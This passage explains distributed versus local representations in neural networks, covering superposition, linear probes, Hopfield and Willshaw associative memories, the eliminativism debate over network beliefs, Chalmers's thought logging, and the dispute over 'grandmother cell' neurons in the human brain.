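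Olah calls the unused patterns "holes", and they make room for superposition when only a few features are present at once. Sixteen features in any combination need 16 units. If at most two can be present, there are 1 + 16 + 120 = 137 combinations, so eight units have enough patterns. But having enough patterns does not guarantee that a simple procedure can recover the features. Shi and colleagues report that if k features may be active together, the number of units needed to recover them all with one fixed set of weighted sums grows almost as fast as the square of k. With a procedure that searches for the few features that best explain the activations, the number needed grows in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

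People often credit distributed representations both with generalizing and with representing more features than there are neurons. Olah suspects that these benefits trade off, because generalization comes from composition and the extra features come from superposition. He is right for features that combine freely. But an object has only one colour, so the mixed code can use fewer units and still let a network apply what it learns about one green object to another.

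### What a weighted sum can select

A later unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold can select any set of objects from the local code. To select black circles and white triangles, it can give the units for those two objects a weight of 1, give the others a weight of 0 and use a threshold of 0.5.

The colour-and-shape code does not allow this selection. Let b, w, c and t be the weights from the black, white, circle and triangle units, and θ the threshold:

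- Accepting both objects requires b + c > θ and w + t > θ, so b + c + w + t > 2θ.
- Rejecting black triangles and white circles requires b + t ≤ θ and w + c ≤ θ, so b + c + w + t ≤ 2θ.

This same contradiction kept single-letter units from separating *wig* and *leg* from *weg* and *lig*. The six-unit mixed code has the same limits, because A, B and C can give the four colours any four weights if the threshold is adjusted to match. For example, A + B − C is 2 for green and 0 for every other colour.

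In the dense code, no threshold on a weighted sum of the units can pick out even a single colour. The red circle (0011) and the red square (1100) between them turn on each unit once, and so do the green circle (1010) and the green square (0101). Whatever the weights, the sums for the two red objects add up to the same total as the sums for the two green ones, so no threshold can have both red objects above it and neither green one. Similar arguments rule out every other colour and every shape in the table.

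Olah says that only the local code allows a later unit to select black circles and white triangles. But a dense code can also allow this, depending on which pattern it assigns to each object. In the table, black circles and white triangles have the patterns 0110 and 0111, so a unit with weights of −1, 1, 1 and 0 and a threshold of 1.5 selects exactly these two objects. The 16 objects form 65,536 possible sets. A later unit can select any of these sets from the local code, 6,902 of them from the colour-and-shape code or the six-unit mixed code, and 1,882 from any four-unit code.

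The assignment determines which 1,882 sets these are. If units 1 and 2 represented colour and units 3 and 4 represented shape, a later unit could select any single colour or shape. So the dense code is hard to use both because it has so few units and because its patterns were assigned without regard to colour or shape.

### Why a probe can find "red" in the local code

Researchers often test what a network represents by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of the network's activations, to predict some property. A probe for red would work perfectly on the local code by giving each of the four red-object units a weight of 1. Olah observes that the code still does not seem to have a red feature.

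This is because nothing in the code groups those four units together. A probe for "red circle, green cross, black square or white triangle" would work equally well. The grouping comes from the labels the researcher used to fit the probe. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a safeguard in which a probe's success is compared with its success on a control task, such as predicting arbitrary labels. On the local code, the probe would do equally well on both tasks. On the colour-and-shape code, it would fail on most arbitrary labels, so its success with red would be informative.

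The problem also arises in larger networks. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed two hidden variables through a fixed random transformation and then through a small network. When the network was about 100 units wide, a linear probe recovered the variables almost perfectly, even if the network was untrained and its weights were random. They therefore recommend also predicting the activations from the variables. In networks 1,024 units wide, the variables explained over 99% of the variation in activations after training with a penalty on large weights, but only about 20% in the random network.

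The coloured shapes give a similar result. If all 16 objects are equally common, a linear prediction from colour and shape explains all the variation in the colour-and-shape code but only 40% of the variation in the local code. Kutluozen and colleagues caution that a low score rules out only a representation in which the variables are both dominant and linear, and that a high score does not prove that such a representation exists.

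A probe can also create a combination that the network lacks. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives the example of a network that represents red and triangle separately, where a probe that adds the two may seem to have found a "red triangle" feature. A failed probe can mislead too, since a linear probe for red fails on the dense code even though the four units together determine the colour exactly.

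Shi and colleagues rank claims about features on six levels, and a successful probe supports only the lower ones. To claim that a network uses red, a researcher would have to change the supposed red feature and check that the network's behaviour changes as expected.

### Van Gelder's definition and an objection

Long before Olah, van Gelder distinguished merely extended representations, such as Feldman's spare copies, from ones whose contents share resources. According to LibreTexts, his 1991 analysis holds that being extended is not enough to make a representation distributed. Some psychologists hold that mental images are extended over areas of the brain, yet mental images are a standard example in the classical theories that network researchers wanted to replace.

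Van Gelder argued in his thesis, *Distributed Representation*, that the essence of distribution is shared storage, with "multiple contents represented over the same space". He called this superposition, but he used the term more broadly than Olah does because he did not require more features than dimensions. His term also covers connections when one set of weights stores many associations. He accepted that sharing comes in degrees, since a unit may serve few contents or many, and that the degree depends on how one defines and measures the resources.

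LibreTexts objects that ordinary lists of features share storage too. If a symbolic model describes canaries and robins by features such as "has wings", both concepts use the same feature. Shared storage therefore does not distinguish neural networks from classical models.

*Superpositional connectionism*, by the philosopher Andy Clark (1993), granted that classical models can also break concepts down into small features. In his view, networks differ because they create many distributed representations and store them on top of one another. The effects appear mainly during learning and when a network goes on to learn new tasks. This fits the recovery of untrained words in Hinton's word network. By contrast, one can correct the entry for canaries in a list of features without affecting the entry for robins.

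Clark's reply preserves a difference between networks and feature lists, but shared storage is too broad a category to help someone read a code. It includes both the colour-and-shape code, where four objects share the red unit, and the dense code, where eight objects with nothing in common share unit 1.

### Which codes an observer can read

Spreading an object over identical copies does not change how easy a code is to read, and composition makes it easier. An observer needs eight labels for the colour-and-shape code and 16 for the local one. The advantage grows with the number of properties. Twenty properties that can each be present or absent need 20 labels but form over a million combinations. Olah considers this kind of distribution critical to any hope of understanding large networks, because researchers can study each property separately.

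An observer can't read a rotated code one unit at a time, but can read it after finding the right directions. Superposition is harder to read because there are more features than units, so no rotation can give each feature its own unit. In the mixed code, someone who knows that A + B − C means green can still read the colour, but only by looking at three units. The dense code has no such rule for colours or shapes, so the observer needs the whole table.

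Removing units has a similar result. LibreTexts describes an experiment by Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), who trained a network on a logic problem and then removed its 16 middle units one at a time. The more local a unit was, the more severe and specific the deficit. If the colour-and-shape code lost its red unit, it would lose only the colour of red objects. Removing unit 1 from the dense code would make it confuse red circles with black crosses, and would also make the objects in seven other pairs indistinguishable from each other.

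## Items stored in shared connections: associative memory and the sixteen-proposition network

The codes for coloured shapes describe activations, but a network's lasting knowledge is in the weights of its connections. In an associative memory, these connections store whole patterns of activity, and the network can recall a whole pattern from part of it.

A conventional computer stores each item at a numbered address and needs that number to fetch it. People recall items by their content. *An entropic associative memory* describes human recall as constructive and a computer's as mere reproduction of what is stored. Hinton and colleagues point out that many people can quickly think of an intelligent actor who is also a politician, and can often do so even if one of the clues is wrong. A computer can work out an address from part of an item's content only if the clues contain no errors and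 its designer knows in advance which ones will be used. Otherwise it has to search for the item that fits best.

Hinton and colleagues describe an alternative in which all items are patterns over the same units. A partial description turns on some of the units, and the connections between units complete the pattern. Storing a pattern changes the weights so that the network can re-create it later, without keeping a copy while the pattern is inactive. Each weight helps store many patterns, so no pattern is stored in a particular place.

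### Three patterns in one set of weights

The best-known memory of this kind is the network that the physicist John Hopfield described in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). The network recovers an entire memory from any sufficiently large part. Each unit has the value +1 or −1 and connects to all the others.

Caprioti, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning About Learning*, a tutorial for physics students, explain how to set the weights. For each pair of units, one multiplies their two values in the pattern, which gives +1 if they agree and −1 if they differ. The full table of these products is the pattern's outer product with itself. To store several patterns, one adds their tables together. Here are three patterns over eight units:

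| Pattern | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| C | + | − | + | + | + | − | + | − |

And here are the weights that store all three:

| Unit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
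| 3 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| 6 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −3 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| 8 | −3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Units 1 and 2 have the same value in patterns A and B but different values in C, so the weight between them is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. (Most versions set each unit's connection to itself to zero, which would not change the outcomes here.) Every pattern affects every weight, so the relation between the stored patterns and the weights that store them is as many-to-many as it can be. A weight of 3 or −3 shows that all three patterns agree on whether the two units have the same value. A weight of 1 or −1 shows that one pattern differs from the other two, but not which one.

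Suppose the network receives a damaged copy of A in which unit 1 is −1 instead of +1. Each unit takes the sign of its weighted total. For unit 1 the total is −3 + 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 4, so it returns to +1. The signs of the other seven totals match A, so the network recovers A in one step.

The interference from other stored patterns depends on their overlap with the pattern present. The overlap of two patterns is the sum of their unit-by-unit products. It is 8 for a pattern with itself, 0 for A with B and 2 for A with C. When an intact copy of A is present, each unit's total is 8 times its value in A, plus 0 times its value in B, plus 2 times its value in C. Unit 1 therefore gets 8 + 2 = 10 and unit 2 gets 8 − 2 = 6. The signal has a size of 8 and the interference, also known as crosstalk, has a size of 2. A unit takes the wrong value only if the interference opposes the signal and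 is larger.

### How much the weights can hold

Interference grows with the number of patterns. Caprioti and colleagues calculate that, for a signal of size 1, the interference from random patterns has a mean of zero and a variance of P/N, where P is the number of patterns and N the number of units. For 138 patterns and 1,000 units, the standard deviation is √0.138, or about 0.37. The interference then exceeds the signal at about 0.4% of the units, so around four units flip even if the network starts from a perfect copy of a stored pattern. With more patterns than this, the first errors can cause further errors until recall fails.

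The capacity of a Hopfield network with N units is usually given as about 0.138N patterns, if a few errors are acceptable. This figure assumes a very large network and independent random patterns in which each unit is equally likely to be +1 or −1. Stojnic (2024), in *Capacity of the Hebbian-Hopfield network associative memory*, notes that the figure comes from methods of statistical physics, and that an earlier rigorous proof reached only 0.113N. If the recalled pattern must have no errors, the capacity is about N/(2 log N), using natural logarithms, or 72 patterns for 1,000 units. *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* (2017) uses a stricter result, N/(4 log N), which gives 36.

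These limits depend on how the weights are set as well as on the sharing. According to *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024), a rule that accounts for correlations between patterns removes the crosstalk and raises the capacity to N patterns. *Redundancy Maximization as a Principle of Associative Memory Learning in Hopfield Networks* (2025) gives 2N as the theoretical upper bound. Later designs exceed this bound by changing how the units interact. In some of these "modern Hopfield networks", the capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. *Modern Hopfield Networks for graph embedding* notes that the attention mechanism in transformers is a special case of these networks.

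Sparse patterns also let a memory store many more items. In *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (1969), Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins had already proposed what became a standard memory model, in which each connection is either on or off. Willshaw later wrote that the group wanted devices that would store information "in a nonlocal fashion". The memory holds pairs of patterns, each with exactly M of N units active. Storing a pair turns on every connection from an active input unit to an active output unit. In recall, an output unit comes on if its connections from all M active input units are on.

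Each pair uses M² of the N² connections. If the patterns are independent, about half of all connections are on after 0.69 × N²/M² pairs (0.69 is ln 2). An output unit that should stay off then has a (1/2)^M chance of coming on. With N = 1,024 and M = 10, the memory holds about 7,300 pairs, and each recall turns on about one wrong unit. Hopfield's network would hold about 140 patterns with the same number of units, but a pattern with 10 active units out of 1,024 carries only about 78 bits of information, while one of Hopfield's carries 1,024. A fairer measure is the share of its storage that the memory uses, which *Competitive learning to generate sparse representations for associative memory* (2023) puts at 69% of the bits in the table of connections under the best conditions.

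At this load, about half of the 100 connections that store a pair also serve at least one other pair. Turning off all 100 would erase the pair but damage others. Turning off only the unshared connections would erase that pair alone, but they can't be identified from the connections themselves, because each one records only whether at least one pair has used it.

### Chimpanzees, onions and false memories

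Hinton and colleagues regard interference and generalization as the same effect. Storing an item changes many weights slightly. These changes mostly cancel out for an unrelated pattern, because some help and others hinder, but they add up for a similar one. The effect is harmful if the task is to remember a list of unrelated items, and useful if similar things tend to behave alike.

Their example of chimpanzees that like onions can be worked through with numbers. Suppose each ape's pattern has one unit shared by all apes and one unit of its own. The network predicts whether an ape likes onions (1 for yes, 0 for no) by adding the weights from the active units. All weights start at zero, and learning divides each correction equally between the active units. After the network learns that chimpanzees like onions, the weights from the ape unit and the chimpanzee unit are both 0.5. The prediction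 for gorillas, which share the ape unit, rises from 0 to 0.5, although the network was never trained on gorillas.

Now suppose the network also learns that gibbons and orangutans don't like onions, and trains on all three facts until it gets them right. The weight from the ape unit falls to 0.25 and the one from the chimpanzee unit rises to 0.75. The prediction for gorillas is then 0.25, lower than before, because the network now links a liking for onions mostly to chimpanzees rather than to apes in general. If gibbons and orangutans had liked onions too, the weight from the ape unit would have risen to 0.75.

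In a local scheme, the new fact would change only the connections of the chimpanzee unit, and the designer would need a separate process to extend it to gorillas. In a distributed scheme, patterns with no overlap would prevent interference but also this kind of generalization. The drawback of generalizing is that the weight from the ape unit depends on all three facts and does not record any one of them.

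Overlap can also make a network settle on a pattern it never stored. Suppose an empty network of eight units stores pattern A and three relatives, each of which differs from A at unit 1 and at one other unit (2, 3 or 5). The overlap between A and each relative is 4. When a perfect copy of A is present, the total for unit 1 is 8 − 4 − 4 − 4 = −4, so the unit flips to −1. The other seven units keep their values, and the network settles on a pattern that differs from A only at unit 1 and is not one of the four it stored. It settles on the same pattern when it starts from any of the three relatives.

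Caprioti and colleagues call such patterns spurious memories. At every unit, this one has the value that most of the stored patterns have, so it is also a reasonable generalization from them. Hinton and colleagues say a genuine memory is stable because the weights changed when it occurred, whereas a confabulation is stable because of changes that stored several other patterns. An observer who sees only the state the network settles into cannot tell the two apart. Hinton and colleagues see no sharp line between remembering and plausible reconstruction, and they think human memory blurs the two in much the same way.

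### A network that judges sixteen propositions

If no weight belongs to any one item, a mind built this way may seem unable to have separate beliefs. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) defended a version of this claim in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. Eliminativism about beliefs is the view that there are none, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought escaped from burning things. The paper argued that eliminativism is true if certain distributed networks are the right models of human memory. It took no position on whether they are.

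Ramsey, Stich and Garon hold that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states that have meaning and cause other beliefs and behaviour, a view they call propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau knows that the butler claims to have stayed at the village hotel and come back on the morning train. He also believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and everyday psychology assumes that there is a fact about which one did.

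Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network, Network A, to show what a memory without this property would be like. They trained it to judge ten true propositions, such as *dogs have fur*, and six false ones, such as *fish have legs*. The network has 16 input units, eight for the subject and eight for the predicate, so *dogs have fur* is encoded as 11000011 00001111. It also has four middle units and one output unit. Training adjusted the weights and each unit's bias, a constant added to its input, until the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also correctly accepted *cats have legs* and rejected *cats have scales*, neither of which was in the training set.

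They then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen propositions and one more, *fish have eggs*. The weights of the two networks differed in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the added proposition. They argued that no one could pick out a part of either network as the belief that dogs have fur, because many weights and units take part in every answer and each helps encode many propositions. They concluded that it "makes no sense" to ask whether the network used a particular belief on a particular occasion.

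The published input codes make the task easier than it looks. In the original sixteen propositions, the first two digits of the predicate are always 0, and the other six form three pairs of equal digits. The codes for scales, fins and gills each have one pair of 1s, those for fur, paws and legs have two, and the code for fleas has three. A single rule therefore gives all sixteen answers: dogs and cats have the features with at least two pairs of 1s, and fish have those with only one. The rule also gives the right answers for whether cats have legs and whether they have scales. Network A may not have learned exactly this rule, but it could solve the task without storing sixteen separate facts, so it is a weak test of whether a distributed network can store them.

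### Does shared storage rule out separate beliefs?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, sets out the argument. No distinct part of the network represents a given proposition, so the representation of that proposition cannot plausibly cause anything in the network. But everyday psychology requires individual beliefs to be causes. So if the best models of the mind are networks of this kind, everyday psychology is false.

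The claim that no distinct part represents a proposition depends on what counts as a part. In the eight-unit memory, storing pattern B changes every weight, and no group of weights belongs to B alone. Yet subtracting B's outer product from the weight table leaves exactly the weights that would have stored only A and C. B therefore has a distinct part only if a component spread across all the weights counts as one.

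Network B's extra proposition is even easier to separate. The code for *eggs* is 11001000, and the first two digits are 0 in every other predicate's code. One could start with Network A and change only the eight weights from these two input units to the middle units until the network accepted *fish have eggs*. The other sixteen answers would not change, because these weights have no effect when their input units are off. Restoring the eight weights would remove the new belief. The widespread differences between the two networks therefore came from training the second one separately, and adding a proposition did not require them. *Dogs have fur* cannot be separated this way, because other propositions also use all of its input units.

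Ramsey and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They conceded that a network might contain a hidden scheme that encodes propositions separately, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they thought it was up to critics to show that such a scheme is likely. The two examples above show that shared storage can hold separate items, but not that an ordinarily trained network has them.

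They also use "widely distributed" to mean more than the many-to-many criterion requires. In their sense, it must be impossible to isolate the representation of a particular proposition in the units, weights and biases. The eight-unit memory meets the many-to-many criterion but not this definition. The argument therefore has to establish for each network that its contents cannot be isolated, which does not follow from the network being distributed in Hinton's sense.

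Egan objects mainly to the next step, which infers that a belief has no causal role because it has no distinct part in the network. Molecular geneticists say that a gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, although the complex of chemical structures that makes up the gene may have no distinct role in biochemistry. A belief could likewise be a cause without being a separate component at the level of units and weights. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, attack the same step. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are active, every other representation encoded in them must be active too, and they offer a network as a counterexample.

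When A is presented to the eight-unit memory, the network uses every weight, and storing B changed every weight. But B contributes 0 to each unit's total, while A contributes 8 and C contributes 2, so B plays no role in the result. We can tell this only because we know the three stored patterns. Other sets of patterns, with graded values instead of +1 and −1, would add up to the same weights, so the weights alone do not determine how to divide them among stored patterns.

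There is also reason to doubt that everyday psychology requires beliefs to be stored separately. Egan notes that people seldom gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Someone who forgets having unplugged the phone, for example, also forgets that nobody can call. By the age of six or seven, children can explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that they have any view of how the brain stores them. Egan concludes that everyday psychology requires only internal states with meanings and effects. It would be false of people whose movements Martians controlled remotely, but storing memories in shared connections would not make it false.

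Ramsey and colleagues also argue that "believes that dogs have fur" would be useless for stating scientific laws, because countless networks could store that information and their units and weights may have nothing in common. This argument does not depend on finding a part of a network that stores the belief. But the networks would respond similarly to questions about dogs and fur, and a generalization about those responses can hold regardless of how each network produces them. The argument is stronger against anyone who expects a belief to be stored the same way in every network.

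### Beliefs as activation patterns or dispositions

Some critics proposed that a belief might instead be a pattern of activation in the middle units, since each proposition produces its own pattern. When Network A receives *dogs have fur*, for example, its four middle units take the values 21, 75, 73 and 12. Ramsey and colleagues reply that beliefs last longer than these patterns do. Most readers have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, mostly without thinking about it, but a network has only one activation pattern at a time and loses it when the input changes.

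The network's disposition to produce the pattern whenever it receives the proposition is a lasting alternative. Ramsey and colleagues accept that dispositions last but deny that they can act separately in the way Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train can. In their view, one cannot say whether the disposition for one proposition played a part in the response to another.

Their reply is right about Network A, but that network could not have passed this test, because it takes in one proposition and gives one answer without using any belief to arrive at another. Clouseau's inference has several stages, and a network that worked in stages might first activate a pattern for the closed hotel and then one for the lying butler. An observer could then check whether the pattern for the cancelled train had appeared along the way, and whether suppressing it changed the conclusion.

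Egan combines the two proposals. Lasting beliefs depend on the weights and the network's learning history, while the beliefs active on a given occasion depend on the current activations. She sees no reason why one kind of state should have to account for both. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the same division for AI systems in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), placing dispositional attitudes in a network's weights and occurrent ones, those active at the time, in its activations.

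Chalmers wants researchers to find out which propositions a system represents and what attitude it has to them, because a list of active concepts is not enough. If *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*, and either could be a goal, a belief or a supposition. He proposes "thought logging", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

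Chalmers cites Ramsey and colleagues when he argues that a network can have attitudes such as belief and desire even if nothing in its design corresponds to them. He allows that belief and desire may be poor categories for AI, and would replace them with broader ones if necessary. A thermostat has a goal in this broad sense. An account of the units and weights might predict a system's behaviour better, but Chalmers thinks people would find it hard to follow and it would miss generalizations about why the system acts as it does. He can keep belief-like states because he doesn't require each one to be a separate part of the machinery, the requirement that made shared storage seem a threat to them.

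The methods he reviews can recover some propositions from activations. In one study, researchers gave a network sentences about a miniature world, such as one saying that a key is in a chest, and trained probes to determine which propositions were true there. Another study used one probe for names, one for countries, and a third to detect which name went with which country, and so recovered statements such as "Greg lives in Italy." But the first approach needs a new probe for each proposition, and the second still covers only the kinds of statement the researchers chose beforehand. Both also show only what the network represents about the current input, not what it believes the rest of the time.

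For Network A, an observer can answer that last question without reading the weights. The three animals and seven properties in its original propositions form 21 combinations, so testing all 21 would show which ones it accepts. This does not work for a system with an open-ended range of beliefs. As Chalmers observes, anything that believes *p* arguably also believes *p or q* for every *q*, so a complete log of its beliefs could be infinite. He suggests logging only active judgements, or searching the system's attitudes for those that meet a given criterion.

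## Neurons that respond to one person: the dispute over local codes in the brain

Researchers can inspect every unit and weight of an artificial network, but they can record only a tiny sample of the neurons in a living brain. A few of the recorded neurons seem to represent one particular person, and researchers have disputed since 2009 whether these neurons are local representations.

### The Jennifer Aniston neuron

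Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes in people with severe epilepsy to find out where their seizures start. Fine wires at the electrode tips can also record individual neurons while the patient is awake. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) used this method in eight patients to record from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus.

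In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made a neuron respond, and later showed the patient three to eight different views of each person or thing in those pictures. Firing counted as a response only if it exceeded the neuron's usual level by five standard deviations.

Over 21 sessions, the wires picked up signals from 343 single neurons and 650 clusters of neurons whose signals the researchers could not separate. Of these 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and they responded on average to only 2.8% of the pictures shown. Of the 132, 51 responded to different views of the same thing, and for 38 of those 51 it was a person.

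One neuron in the left hippocampus fired about five times in response to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and was almost silent for most of the other pictures. Its responses separated the seven pictures of her alone from the other 80 without error. It did not respond to pictures of her with Brad Pitt. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. A name looks nothing like a face, so shared visual features can't explain this. One cluster of neurons responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House.

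Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that each of these neurons stands for one thing. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people or things, although six of the eight were clusters, in which a different neuron could have responded to each. The researchers had also tested only a tiny share of what a patient might recognize. If a neuron responded to just one thing, they would have been very lucky to find it within half an hour.

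Larger studies have since found many more such neurons. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 1,415 neurons and clusters in 17 patients. Of the 339 that responded to pictures, 314 responded to exactly one, and 86 of those also responded to the matching written name. In the hippocampus and amygdala, these 86 also fired more while patients recalled the person or object from a story, before they saw the picture again.

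### Grandmother cells

Neuroscientists call a neuron that stands for one particular person or thing a grandmother cell. The name comes from a story Jerome Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. As Zimmer (2009) retells it, a surgeon removes all the neurons that represent a patient's overbearing mother. The patient still remembers the blintzes he ate every Thursday night but has no idea who cooked them. The surgeon then goes looking for grandmother cells. For decades the idea served mainly as a joke or as a theory for textbooks to reject.

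The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers tried to revive the idea of grandmother cells in *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009). He argued that highly selective neurons are what one would expect if the brain had dedicated neurons for familiar words, faces and objects. In his view, weaker responses to other things don't count against this. For example, the unit for *blue* in the interactive activation model of reading also responds weakly to *blur*. Bowers's test is therefore "whether the neuron codes for more than one thing", however many things it responds to. He explained the hypothesis further in a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. It holds that a neuron responds most strongly to one familiar category and less strongly to similar ones, and that the brain identifies the category when the neuron's firing passes a threshold.

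Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, mention two reasons other researchers have proposed for why a brain might use such neurons. Selective neurons could let it learn new things quickly without overwriting old ones, and hold several items in mind at once without mixing them up. Distributed codes are prone to overwriting because they share weights, and to mix-ups like the one in Hinton's example of the two dots.

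### How a shared neuron can look dedicated

Plaut and McClelland argued in their 2010 reply that nobody can test a neuron on everything. They cited, as a typical example, a study of monkeys in which one neuron out of 850 responded strongly to one of 27 faces and weakly to another. That neuron may have been responding to some detail that was distinctive among those 27 faces but common elsewhere. It is also unclear what the other 849 neurons were doing. A defender of grandmother cells could say that these other neurons stood for faces the monkey was not shown, but then the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too.

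When researchers test only a small sample of things, neurons that respond to many things can look dedicated to one. Suppose every neuron responds to a random 2 in every 1,000 things a patient knows, and the researchers show the patient 100 of them. About 82% of neurons will respond to nothing, 16% to exactly one thing and fewer than 2% to more than one. Nine out of ten responsive neurons will look dedicated to one thing, even though a patient who knows 25,000 things has about 50 for each neuron. In the recordings by Niediek and colleagues, 93% of responsive neurons and clusters responded to exactly one picture. The comparison is rough, because the pictures in that study had been chosen for producing responses, but a high proportion of this kind is not evidence that the neurons are dedicated to one thing.

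Plaut and McClelland cite a 2008 analysis by Quian Quiroga and others, who estimated that 2 in 1,000 neurons in the medial temporal lobe respond to any one familiar thing. The region has about a billion neurons, so around two million respond to each thing. If a patient knows K things, there are K × 2 million pairs of a thing and a neuron that responds to it, or an average of 0.002 × K things per neuron. The same analysis gives a range of 50 to 150 things per neuron, which corresponds to a patient who knows between 25,000 and 75,000 things.

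Bowers suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli might all be images of the same person. Plaut and McClelland replied that the estimate is based on the proportion of distinct stimuli that a neuron responds to, which is between 0.2% and 1%. If a neuron responded to only one thing, that thing would be at least 0.2% of everything there is to respond to, so there could be at most 500 things in all.

If the estimate is even roughly right, these neurons meet the many-to-many criterion. A single neuron is still very informative. When it fires, it narrows 25,000 possibilities to about 50, while a unit in Touretzky and Hinton's memory narrows 15,625 triples only to 216.

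Researchers can test every input to a small artificial network. Gale and colleagues trained networks to sort 500 patterns into ten classes. They counted a middle unit as local if its activations for all members of one class were clearly separate from its activations for all other patterns. Usually between 0 and 10% of the middle units passed, so ordinary training can produce some units that are local across the full set of inputs. But the members of each class shared a block of identical digits, and the local units disappeared when the researchers randomly switched off about 40% of that block. The result therefore applies to classes whose members share a reliable common feature, which a familiar person's face and written name do not.

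### Activity, knowledge and toast

Plaut and McClelland also base an objection on their distinction between activity and knowledge. A recording shows which neurons are active when a patient sees Jennifer Aniston, but not which connections enable the patient to recognize her. Recording alone therefore cannot show that a patient's knowledge of Aniston depends on one neuron, as the reading model's knowledge of *time* depends on one unit, and nobody has shown this by other means.

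They also doubt that a theory of local representation can specify what counts as one thing. Grandmothers are an easy case, but people see many objects only once. They imagine a slice of toast that Bowers had for breakfast on February 28, 2009. He could not already have had a neuron for that slice, so under a local theory he must have recognized it through a neuron for a class of things. Toast varies in its bread, browning and topping, and any of these differences may matter on some occasion. However finely the theory divides toast into classes, a single neuron will respond to slices that differ in ways that matter. If instead every past slice has its own neuron, recognizing a new slice depends on many of these neurons together, so the representation is no longer local.

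Bowers quotes his 2010 answer that his theory requires a dedicated neuron only for classes of familiar things that a person can identify. McClelland would need one for a particular tulip on his dining table only if he could tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip neuron would be enough, and the particular tulip's vividness may come from the other neurons active at various levels of his visual system.

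Bowers makes the same point about a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao, who found that neurons in a monkey's visual system each respond to one dimension of a 50-dimensional "face space", so that about 200 neurons together represent a face. Many took this to rule out grandmother cells. Bowers disagrees because the faces were unfamiliar to the monkeys, and he says no one ever expected dedicated neurons for unfamiliar faces.

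His answer removes the objection that a brain has too few neurons for everything it could see. Only the class "tulip" has a local code, and a pattern over many neurons represents the differences between individual tulips. But his answer gives no independent way to list the classes, since people can identify toast as finely or as coarsely as the occasion requires.

Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, defends local representation using a looser definition, under which a neuron is local if its activity has a meaning on its own, even if it responds to many things at a higher level, as a letter unit responds to many words. He cites an experiment in which patients saw two overlapping images and tried to make one of them clearer by thinking about it. A computer adjusted the images according to the firing of neurons that responded to them, and patients succeeded in 596 of 864 trials, or 69%.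 Roy takes this as proof that a single neuron can be interpreted on its own. But the possible images were fixed in advance, and the computer compared the firing of one neuron with that of another. A neuron whose firing distinguishes Aniston from a few other candidates may still respond to dozens of other things the patient knows.

### How sparse and how unrelated

Bowers had divided distributed codes into three types: dense, coarse and sparse. Plaut and McClelland replace these with two scales. Sparsity is the fraction of neurons that a thing activates. Perplexity, as they call it, is how unrelated the things that activate a neuron are to one another. The two can vary separately. A neuron in a rat's hippocampus responds to few places, so the code is sparse, but it may respond to different places in two very similar enclosures, so its perplexity is high. In the colour-and-shape code, the red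 unit has low perplexity because everything it responds to is red.

Plaut and McClelland deny that their approach predicts any particular position on these scales, because networks develop whatever code suits the task. Denser activity helps a network generalize when similar inputs need similar responses, while sparser activity avoids interference when the pairings are arbitrary, as with faces and names. So a highly selective neuron doesn't refute their approach. But because the approach allows for every kind of code, finding any one kind gives it little support.

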